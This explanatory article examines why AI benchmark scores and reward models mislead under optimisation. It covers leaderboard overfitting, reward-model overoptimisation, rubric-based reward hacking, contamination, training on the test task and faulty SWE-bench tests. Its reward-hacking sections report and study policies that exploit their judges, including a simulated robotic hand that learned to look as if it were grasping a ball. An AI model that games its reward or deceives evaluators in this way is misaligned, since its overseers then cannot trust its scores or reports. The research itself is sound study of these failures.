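The ranking also became less reliable near the top of the scale. *ImageNet*'s labels contain mistakes, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a reassessed set. The two were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the best. Several models agreed with the reassessed labels more often than the original labels did. Models that accurate can gain points on the original test by reproducing its mistakes, which can weaken the correlation even if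 nobody has overfitted to the individual test images.

### Why rankings held up better than scores

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Kaggle and ImageNot studies, concludes from this research that rankings, rather than scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Scores change even between similar datasets, while the order of the models often stays the same. On this view, benchmarks could drive progress for years even though their scores were a poor guide to performance elsewhere. A researcher deciding which of two designs to develop further needs only their order. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), machine learning researchers largely justify new methods by showing that they outperform the best earlier result.

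A hospital that wants to know whether a model makes few enough mistakes needs an accurate score, not just a correct ranking of models. An article from the Stanford AIMS Lab likens a benchmark to a compass when it is used to compare models and to a certificate when the score itself matters, and adds that the first use needs evidence too. Salaudeen and Hardt likewise limit their claim to comparisons between models.

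Hardt's thesis explains why researchers can tolerate some errors in a test. Random labelling mistakes lower the scores of good and bad models alike. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of his group's work, reports a proof that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per item, which leaves more effort for labelling additional items. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because a model can learn to repeat them.

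Researchers have proposed several reasons why overfitting stayed so small. Blum and Hardt suggest that most developers only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best on the test set. They ignore small differences and failed attempts, so they learn far less than the attacker who records every score. Recht and colleagues add that developers used similar training methods on the same training data, which may have left few models that could do unusually well on a particular test set. The networks they examined made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation, but they couldn't tell from their data which reason mattered more. Larger test sets also reduce overfitting, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

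Much of this evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers, although Recht and colleagues released their new test sets and Kaggle's records are public. The evidence also covers image classifiers and prediction contests from before large language models. Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute essay that language models have strained the arrangement in three ways.

Developers no longer train on a common dataset but on vast amounts of web text, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more material resembling the test. Language models can also attempt almost any task, so organisers combine many tests into one ranking, which can make the order unstable. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Now two weak models join.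 They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, organisers turn to other models as judges, which tend to favour their own output. Statistical corrections can combine a judge's verdicts with a small number of reliable human labels. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. According to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026), he thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can still be fixed.

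### Test designs that limit leakage

If published scores leak information about a test set, an organiser can publish less. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard on this principle, the *Ladder*. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and records the competitor's best published error rate so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser computes its error rate on the secret answers.
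3. If the new rate is lower than the recorded one by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and it becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old record again.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so with a step of one point a competitor can improve the record only about 100 times. Every other submission gets the same reply, which reveals little. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n questions, the worst-case error of the published record is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 questions, ignoring constants, this is about 0.12 after 1,000 submissions and 0.13 after a million. On an ordinary leaderboard it is 0.3 after 1,000 submissions, and after a million there is no useful guarantee. A later version in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds randomness and improves the dependence on n from n^(−1/3)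 to n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants, this lowers the error for 10,000 questions from 0.046 to 0.025.

The Ladder gives neither credit nor feedback to competitors who make small but real improvements. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step automatically from the statistical uncertainty in the difference between two submissions. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, only a few places in the top ten changed. A competitor with several accounts can also extract more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, for a given error, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same result implies that halving the error takes about eight times as many items.

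The *reusable holdout* handles more general questions than which submission is best. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. The analyst has a training set, and a server keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. When the analyst asks for a quantity such as a model's accuracy, the server computes it on both sets. If the results agree to within a threshold, the server returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, the model has probably overfitted to the training set, and the server returns the holdout result with random noise added. The server stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements.

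The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that changing any single item in the holdout would barely alter the probability of any reply. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that analysts can use the method without understanding this theory. The answers are less exact, though, and analysts can get only a limited number of useful ones. They also need a training set that resembles the holdout, which is hard to arrange for a language model trained on a large part of the web. More generally, Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can use a holdout of n items to accurately answer many more than n² questions of this kind when each may depend on the earlier answers. For a holdout of 10,000 items, that is about 100 million questions.

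Keeping the questions secret is simpler than either method. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend a mixed design, in which the organiser hides the questions and answers but publishes what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their examples include the SAT, the American college admissions test, and the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but outsiders have to trust the organiser to write good ones, which is harder if the organiser also sells services to the companies it ranks.

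Keeping the questions secret is also difficult with commercial AI models, because an organiser usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. Hiding the questions also doesn't remove the information in the scores. The majority-vote attack doesn't require access to an answer key, so an organiser who publishes exact scores for unlimited attempts can still get a misleading leaderboard.

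A *dynamic benchmark* replaces the fixed test set. People look for examples that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model with those examples, and the process repeats. The test is meant to become harder as models improve. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. The paper also analyses a hierarchical arrangement of the two activities, which guarantees more progress but is considerably more complex to run. A changing test also makes progress harder to track over time, because scores from different rounds are comparable only if someone reruns the older models on the new questions.

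## Optimising beyond the range where a measure was checked

A fresh test set shows whether a score holds up on new questions of the same kind, but optimisation can produce cases of a different kind, on which nobody has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures on such cases extremal and divide them into two types.

In one type of failure, the proxy leaves out something that mattered little in the observed range. Suppose the quality of an answer depends on its length L, in hundreds of words, as 10L − L². A researcher who has only seen answers of up to 100 words fits a straight line and gets 9L + 0.17. Within that range, where quality runs from 0 to 9, the line is off by at most 0.17. But it predicts a quality of about 45 at 500 words, where true quality peaks at 25, and about 90 at 1,000 words, where true quality is zero.

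In the other type, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes outside the range where it was checked. Suppose the proxy is the number of sources an answer cites, and the goal is the answer's value. Each real source adds one point of value, and each invented source subtracts two. If a model knows five real sources on a topic and invents any others it cites, the proxy and the goal are equal up to five sources. At eight, the proxy is 8 and the goal is −1.

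More data would help in the first example, because precise enough measurements of short answers would reveal the slight curve. In the second example, measuring more answers with five sources or fewer would never reveal the change.

### Reward models and the gold-standard experiment

Reward models are the best-studied case in AI. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains another model, the *policy*, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As training changes the policy's answers, the reward model has to score text less and less like the text it learned from.

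Measuring the damage with human judges would be expensive, because every point on a curve needs many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

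They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they left the policy unchanged, generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they changed the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To put both on one scale, the researchers used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. For each answer that the optimised policy gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and average over all its answers. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. If the policy now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 1,000 attempts, the result is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

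KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an illustration, the best-of-n curve gives these values:

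| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Going from 6 answers to 150 raises the gold score by a quarter of a point, and going on to 22,000 loses it again. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks only at a d of about 20 and returns to zero at about 55. The fitted constants differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did use up far more divergence for the same effect. The KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure that different methods apply. (The second formula also can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

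Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the result for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the fall if the errors are normally distributed, because the goal's average value then keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to the extremal class. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall.

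The experiment also does not measure any difference between the gold model and what people want. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the researchers warned against extrapolating the curves to systems that could do so.

### What later studies confirm and correct

The rise and fall has also appeared under several other training methods. Direct alignment methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with the policy's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the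 general shape is better established than either equation.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons, a share p of possible answers is relevant to any one prompt, and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the largest possible gain is roughly

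σ √(2 · min(K, ln(pM)))

Once K exceeds ln(pM), the data cannot support any further gain, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Extra data therefore raises the ceiling on gain slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, barely more than the 99.0 per cent explained by ln M itself. The square root of M explained only 80.3 per cent. The predicted form had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. The study reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model rather than training policies, and it used no human labels.

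A newer kind of reward model reads two answers and writes a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained such judges for creative writing. Their gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79 per cent of the votes on stories it had not seen. It labelled pairs of stories, and smaller judges learned from those labels either to give a verdict at once or to reason first.

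The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when they supplied the reward for training, the resulting policies reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In one comparison, a policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a policy trained with a judge of the same size but without the special training was at 542. An intermediate version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. A developer who picks the judge with the best test accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the study doesn't show that reasoning caused the problem.

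The gold model itself seems to have been a poor measure of story quality under this much optimisation pressure. In one of the highest-rated settings that Raychev and colleagues audited, 94 per cent of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the policies with verdict-only judges in 42, barely more than the 40 expected by chance.

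Other developers score answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. In a test on medical questions, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained policy with the model it started from. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The trained answers covered more of the required points, but they were also wordier, less relevant and less accurate, and the rubric did not penalise these faults enough. This weakness closely resembles the omitted term in the first example above. The checker applied the rubric correctly, so a better checker would not fix the problem.

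Checkers also make mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that award a high score on a criterion for empty assurances or generic safety advice, even when the required content is missing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decay that Gao and colleagues found, in this case when policies trained on rubrics face prompts unlike those in training. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters most, rather than its average accuracy. This fits the finding that judges' average accuracy on ordinary stories did not predict which judge would train the best policy.

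### Why the goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, because the environment limits which combinations of frequencies can occur. A reward function gives each frequency a fixed weight, so it corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between the directions of two reward functions measures how much they disagree.

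A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let x and y describe a policy's behaviour relative to the starting policy, which is at (0, 0). The proxy is y and the goal is x + y, so the angle between their gradients is 45 degrees. Only policies with x + 2y ≤ 2 are possible.

1. Training raises the proxy by moving straight up, to (0, 1). The proxy and the goal both rise from 0 to 1.
2. The wall blocks any further movement in that direction. The only way to raise the proxy is to slide along the wall, which ends in a corner at (−2, 2).
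3. At the corner, the proxy has reached 2 and the goal has fallen back to 0.

A closer proxy would have avoided this. If the goal were 0.4x + y, about 22 degrees from the proxy, it would have risen from 1 to 1.2 along the wall. The original goal falls even though neither formula changes, because the easy improvements, which raised both the proxy and the goal, have run out.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, using random pairs of goal and proxy. Performance on the goal fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. That percentage depends on the mix of environments and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for language models. The results do show that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimised without such a fall.

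Their account also gives a stopping rule. If the developer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in the proxy per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, that length is 1 and the gain along the wall is 0.45 per unit. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 and training stops at the wall. If θ is 22 degrees, the threshold is 0.37 and training continues to the corner, as it should.

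### Reward hacking as a comparison with a reference policy

After performance on the goal has peaked and begun to fall, the policy may still be better than it was at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* by a stricter test. The proxy must correlate positively with the goal across the situations and actions that occur under some reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. The policy that optimises the proxy must also do worse on the goal than the reference policy. On the illustrative best-of-n curve, performance on the goal falls from d = 2 onwards, but reward hacking in this sense begins only beyond d = 4.

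The first condition excludes measures that never tracked the goal. An earlier definition required that no amount of optimisation could exploit the proxy, a standard that only multiples of the true reward meet. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, which is usually why someone chose it. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the goal is to shorten journeys. Average speed is a good proxy while everyone drives normally. A policy trained to maximise it blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

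The definition leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation under the reference policy, and the researcher measures gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. Like the KL divergence, it compares each outcome's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, but it averages the ratio of these probabilities minus one, instead of the logarithm of the ratio. An outcome that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 999 instead of 6.9.

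In best-of-n sampling with a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. χ² is 4.3, so the goal must improve by at least 0.37 standard deviations. With 100 answers, the proxy gain rises to 2.51 standard deviations, but χ² rises to 49 and the bound becomes negative. The goal may well still improve, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it. A developer can estimate r by checking ordinary behaviour, which makes this guarantee more practical than one that depends on knowing about extreme cases.

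Laidlaw and colleagues compared several limits on divergence in five settings. The table shows the median score on the goal, where higher is better. The scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy with no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
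| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimisation without a limit met the definition of reward hacking in every setting. In insulin dosing, the KL limit on actions did not improve on the reference policy, while the χ² limit on situations and actions improved on it greatly. A policy can stay within a limit on actions by giving only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, even as the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A limit on situations constrains that drift. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting situations and limiting actions are equivalent, and the two RLHF results differ only slightly. The distinction should matter more for systems that act over many steps.

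These figures come from the best setting the researchers tried for each limit. They could identify it because they could see the goal, or at least a stand-in for it. For RLHF, the stand-in was another reward model, which they found a policy could also exploit.

### When the repairs delay the decline and when they prevent it

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy stopped moving sooner, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty prevents the gold score from declining only if it stops the policy at or before the peak. On the illustrative best-of-n curve, a limit at d = 2 keeps the full gain, while a limit at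 d = 3 loses a quarter of it and a limit at d = 0.5 misses more than half.

Limits that are too tight reduce performance. When Raychev and colleagues weakened theirs by a factor of 50, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The weakest limit they tried performed best, so they could not tell how much further they could weaken it before it started to do harm.

Early stopping has a firmer guarantee in theory. Karwowski and colleagues' rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as continuing might worsen results for any goal within the assumed angle, even if results for the actual goal would have kept improving. If the developer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds and the decline can be as bad as with no rule.

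Without a bound on the angle, a developer has to watch for the peak. A stopping point found on one model may not suit another. Raychev and colleagues, using a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, saw the gold rating peak at about step 320 for a policy with 4 billion parameters, but at about step 130 for one with 8 billion. Gao and colleagues had found the peak at almost the same point for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but they measured it by KL divergence rather than training steps, so the results may not conflict. Separate human ratings at regular intervals would show the peak directly, although a developer who reuses the same prompts and raters gradually adapts to them, as with any reused test set.

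A cautious developer can score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the lowest score. If three models give a strange answer 9, 5 and 4, it receives a 4. This delays the decline by removing errors that the models don't share. But if all three have learned that longer answers are better, they will all give a high score to an answer that is far too long. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

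Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because they extend the range in which someone has checked the proxy. In each round, the developer collects comparisons of the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model and optimises against it. Gao and colleagues calculated what k such rounds should achieve if a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. The gold score becomes

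d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

The peak then moves out in proportion to the number of rounds. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, four rounds would move it from a d of about 20 to about 80. This delays the decline but doesn't prevent it if labelling stops while optimisation continues. The gain also can't grow indefinitely, because the formula must fail when each round covers too small a distance. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) runs repeated rounds, but again with a gold model in place of human labellers.

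Similarly, *MetaRubric* revises a rubric's criteria during training in response to the policy's answers, and *Rubric Dropout* masks some of the criteria. Neither helps with a flaw that the human or model judges can't see. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels from people who were fooled in the same way would have rewarded the same behaviour.

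## Training that raises the score more than the ability

Some kinds of training raise a benchmark score without raising the ability that used to produce it. The score can then mislead even if every question and answer looks ordinary, unlike reward model failures that occur when training pushes a model's answers beyond the range where anyone checked the scoring. Misleading benchmark scores of this kind belong to Manheim and Garrabrant's causal class, in which an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.

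A causal diagram makes the problem visible. Each arrow below means that changing the thing on its left changes the thing on its right:

- general training → ability → score
- test items in the training data → memorised answers → score
- practice on the kind of task tested → familiarity with that task → score
- knowledge of details that a faulty test demands → score

People who infer ability from a score assume that most differences between scores come from the top path. The other three paths affect the score without going through ability. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Training on the test task* uses knowledge of the kind of task tested, but not the test items. A *faulty test* rewards something other than a correct solution or rejects correct solutions, and it can do so even if nobody has trained for it.

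*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) draws the same line between contamination and "biased overtraining" on a type of task, but treats both as ways to deceive an evaluation. The distinction matters because they need different remedies, as a small example shows. In a test with four options per question, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, turns that knowledge into the right letter a share f of the time, and otherwise guesses. Its expected score is

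0.25 + 0.75kf

Model A has the knowledge to answer 60 per cent of the questions but has rarely seen this format, so its f is 0.5 and it scores 47.5 per cent. Model B has the knowledge to answer only 50 per cent, but it has practised the format until its f is 1, so it scores 62.5 per cent. If A practises too, it scores 70 per cent and overtakes B without learning any new facts. But if B has also memorised a random quarter of the test, it scores about 72 per cent and leads again, and more practice won't put A back ahead.

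### Newer models and the test task

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't look up how much a model has been trained for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way round this. They tested 56 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, a set of four-option questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems that take several steps.

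They divided the models at November 2023. From about then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task. Some developers had added instructions and answers to the main training data, and others had chosen their mix of data by checking which mix did best on benchmarks. The researchers then fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

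A is accuracy and C is training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Accuracy stays at the chance level r until log C reaches c, then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

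The researchers next gave every model the same further training, or *fine-tuning*. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical examples. The older models improved greatly, often starting at chance and gaining ten points or more, while the newer ones gained little. After fine-tuning, θ was close to zero on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

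They also fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the lead. The team then trained a classifier to tell old models from new ones by their compute and accuracy. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 65 per cent of the time on MMLU and 74 per cent on GSM8K. When the older models were first trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy fell to 52 or 53 per cent.

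Contamination could also have produced the original gaps, since published test questions had more time to enter newer models' training data. Changing the question format helps to separate the two explanations. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use a *cloze* format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but a gap about as large as MMLU's appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options. MMLU's own gap disappeared in the cloze format. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly gained skill at multiple-choice questions.

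The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, which had no comparable change of format. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematical examples may teach an older model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. If so, the result shows that the older models could catch up with modest effort, not that they had the ability all along. A gap that is not statistically significant also need not be zero. In the causal analysis, the newer models' remaining advantage after fine-tuning was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. The 95 per cent range therefore includes a real advantage of up to about 6 points on GSM8K, but barely more than 1 on MMLU.

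On five harder benchmarks, the same fine-tuning had mixed results. It removed the gap on GPQA and MuSR, and cut it by 40 per cent on BBH, where it was no longer significant. It cut the gap by only 19 per cent on MMLU Pro and 33 per cent on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining gaps were significant. The researchers suspected a mismatch, since MMLU Pro questions have ten options and most of their fine-tuning examples had four. When they removed six wrong options from each question, leaving four, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That fits their explanation, but some of the remaining gap may be real progress.

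Unequal preparation inflated scores and weakened the association. Newer models scored higher than expected for their compute, and preparing all 56 models equally also changed their ranking. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21. The Qwen 1.5 models had seemed far better than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given level of compute, but after equal preparation all three families followed much the same trend.

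Researchers had described some abilities as *emergent* because small models score at chance and accuracy rises quickly beyond a certain size. On MMLU, much of this apparent jump came from small models' trouble with the format. Older models began to beat chance at about 10²² operations of training compute, but after practice on 64,000 examples they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, a seventeenth as much. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of training compute explained 63 per cent of the variation in their accuracy before this practice and 95 per cent after it.

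### Giving every model the same preparation

A single benchmark can't show whether preparing models equally makes its score a better measure of general ability or merely changes the score. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) therefore examined how well benchmarks agree with each other. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They call this procedure *train-before-test*.

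They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Train-before-test raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, this halved the share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed, from 24 to 12 per cent on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It had been poor even among tests of the same skill. Within mathematics, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

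*Principal component analysis* describes the same change in another way. It finds the single number per model that best accounts for its scores on all the benchmarks, then a second number for what remains, and so on. The first component's share of the variation in scores rose from 70 to 86 per cent, and to 93 per cent among Qwen models alone. It also rose with training compute. Differences in preparation across models and benchmarks had hidden part of this regularity.

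Fine-tuning might instead have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's *perplexity*, or how badly it predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ of 0.78). If fine-tuning had imposed an arbitrary common order, a measurement taken beforehand should not have predicted it. The check failed for models already tuned to follow instructions (τ of 0.51), because such tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text while raising their benchmark scores.

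The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes agreement easier to reach. The correlations would probably be lower among a few frontier models of similar ability, because the range would be narrower. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased agreement. Zhang and colleagues dropped six because fine-tuning behaved oddly on them, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Only two of the 24 they kept required the model to write out an answer, so the study provides little evidence about long tasks such as programming.

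Train-before-test also needs training data, which many recent benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial developers do not readily give. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers for the limits on fine-tuning, but an outside evaluator still can't apply the method to many of the models that people most want to compare. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because agreement between benchmarks means an evaluator needs fewer of them.

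Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, remove the need for a training set. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with its most common one. The correct answers play no part.

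Wang and Heckel's method trains on the test questions, which could contaminate the results, so they trained models on one half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The method was also more stable than fine-tuning on outside data. When they fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different sources, its score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. With their own method, changing the initial question changed the score by less than one point.

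One experiment gave the same preparation to a base model for mathematics and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. In published results, these versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, although that figure comes from several papers whose test conditions may have differed. After equal preparation, the lead almost vanished. The base model had by then received reinforcement learning too, so the experiment shows how little training it needed to catch up. A version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, which suggests that it had gained something beyond familiarity with the type of test.

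### What went wrong with SWE-bench

Preparing models equally corrects for differences in practice, but it can't remove memorised answers or fix a bad test. SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks, has had both problems. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request from a public software project, along with the project's code from before the request was resolved. The model must write a change that resolves it, without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests written for the original change now succeed and existing functions still work. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, after engineers filtered out tasks they judged unfair.

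OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, withdrew its support. The best score had crept from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know what lay behind the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

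- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the task did not describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so these percentages do not describe the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make scores too low, and they number about 82, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 per cent, so the leading models were already close to the limit.

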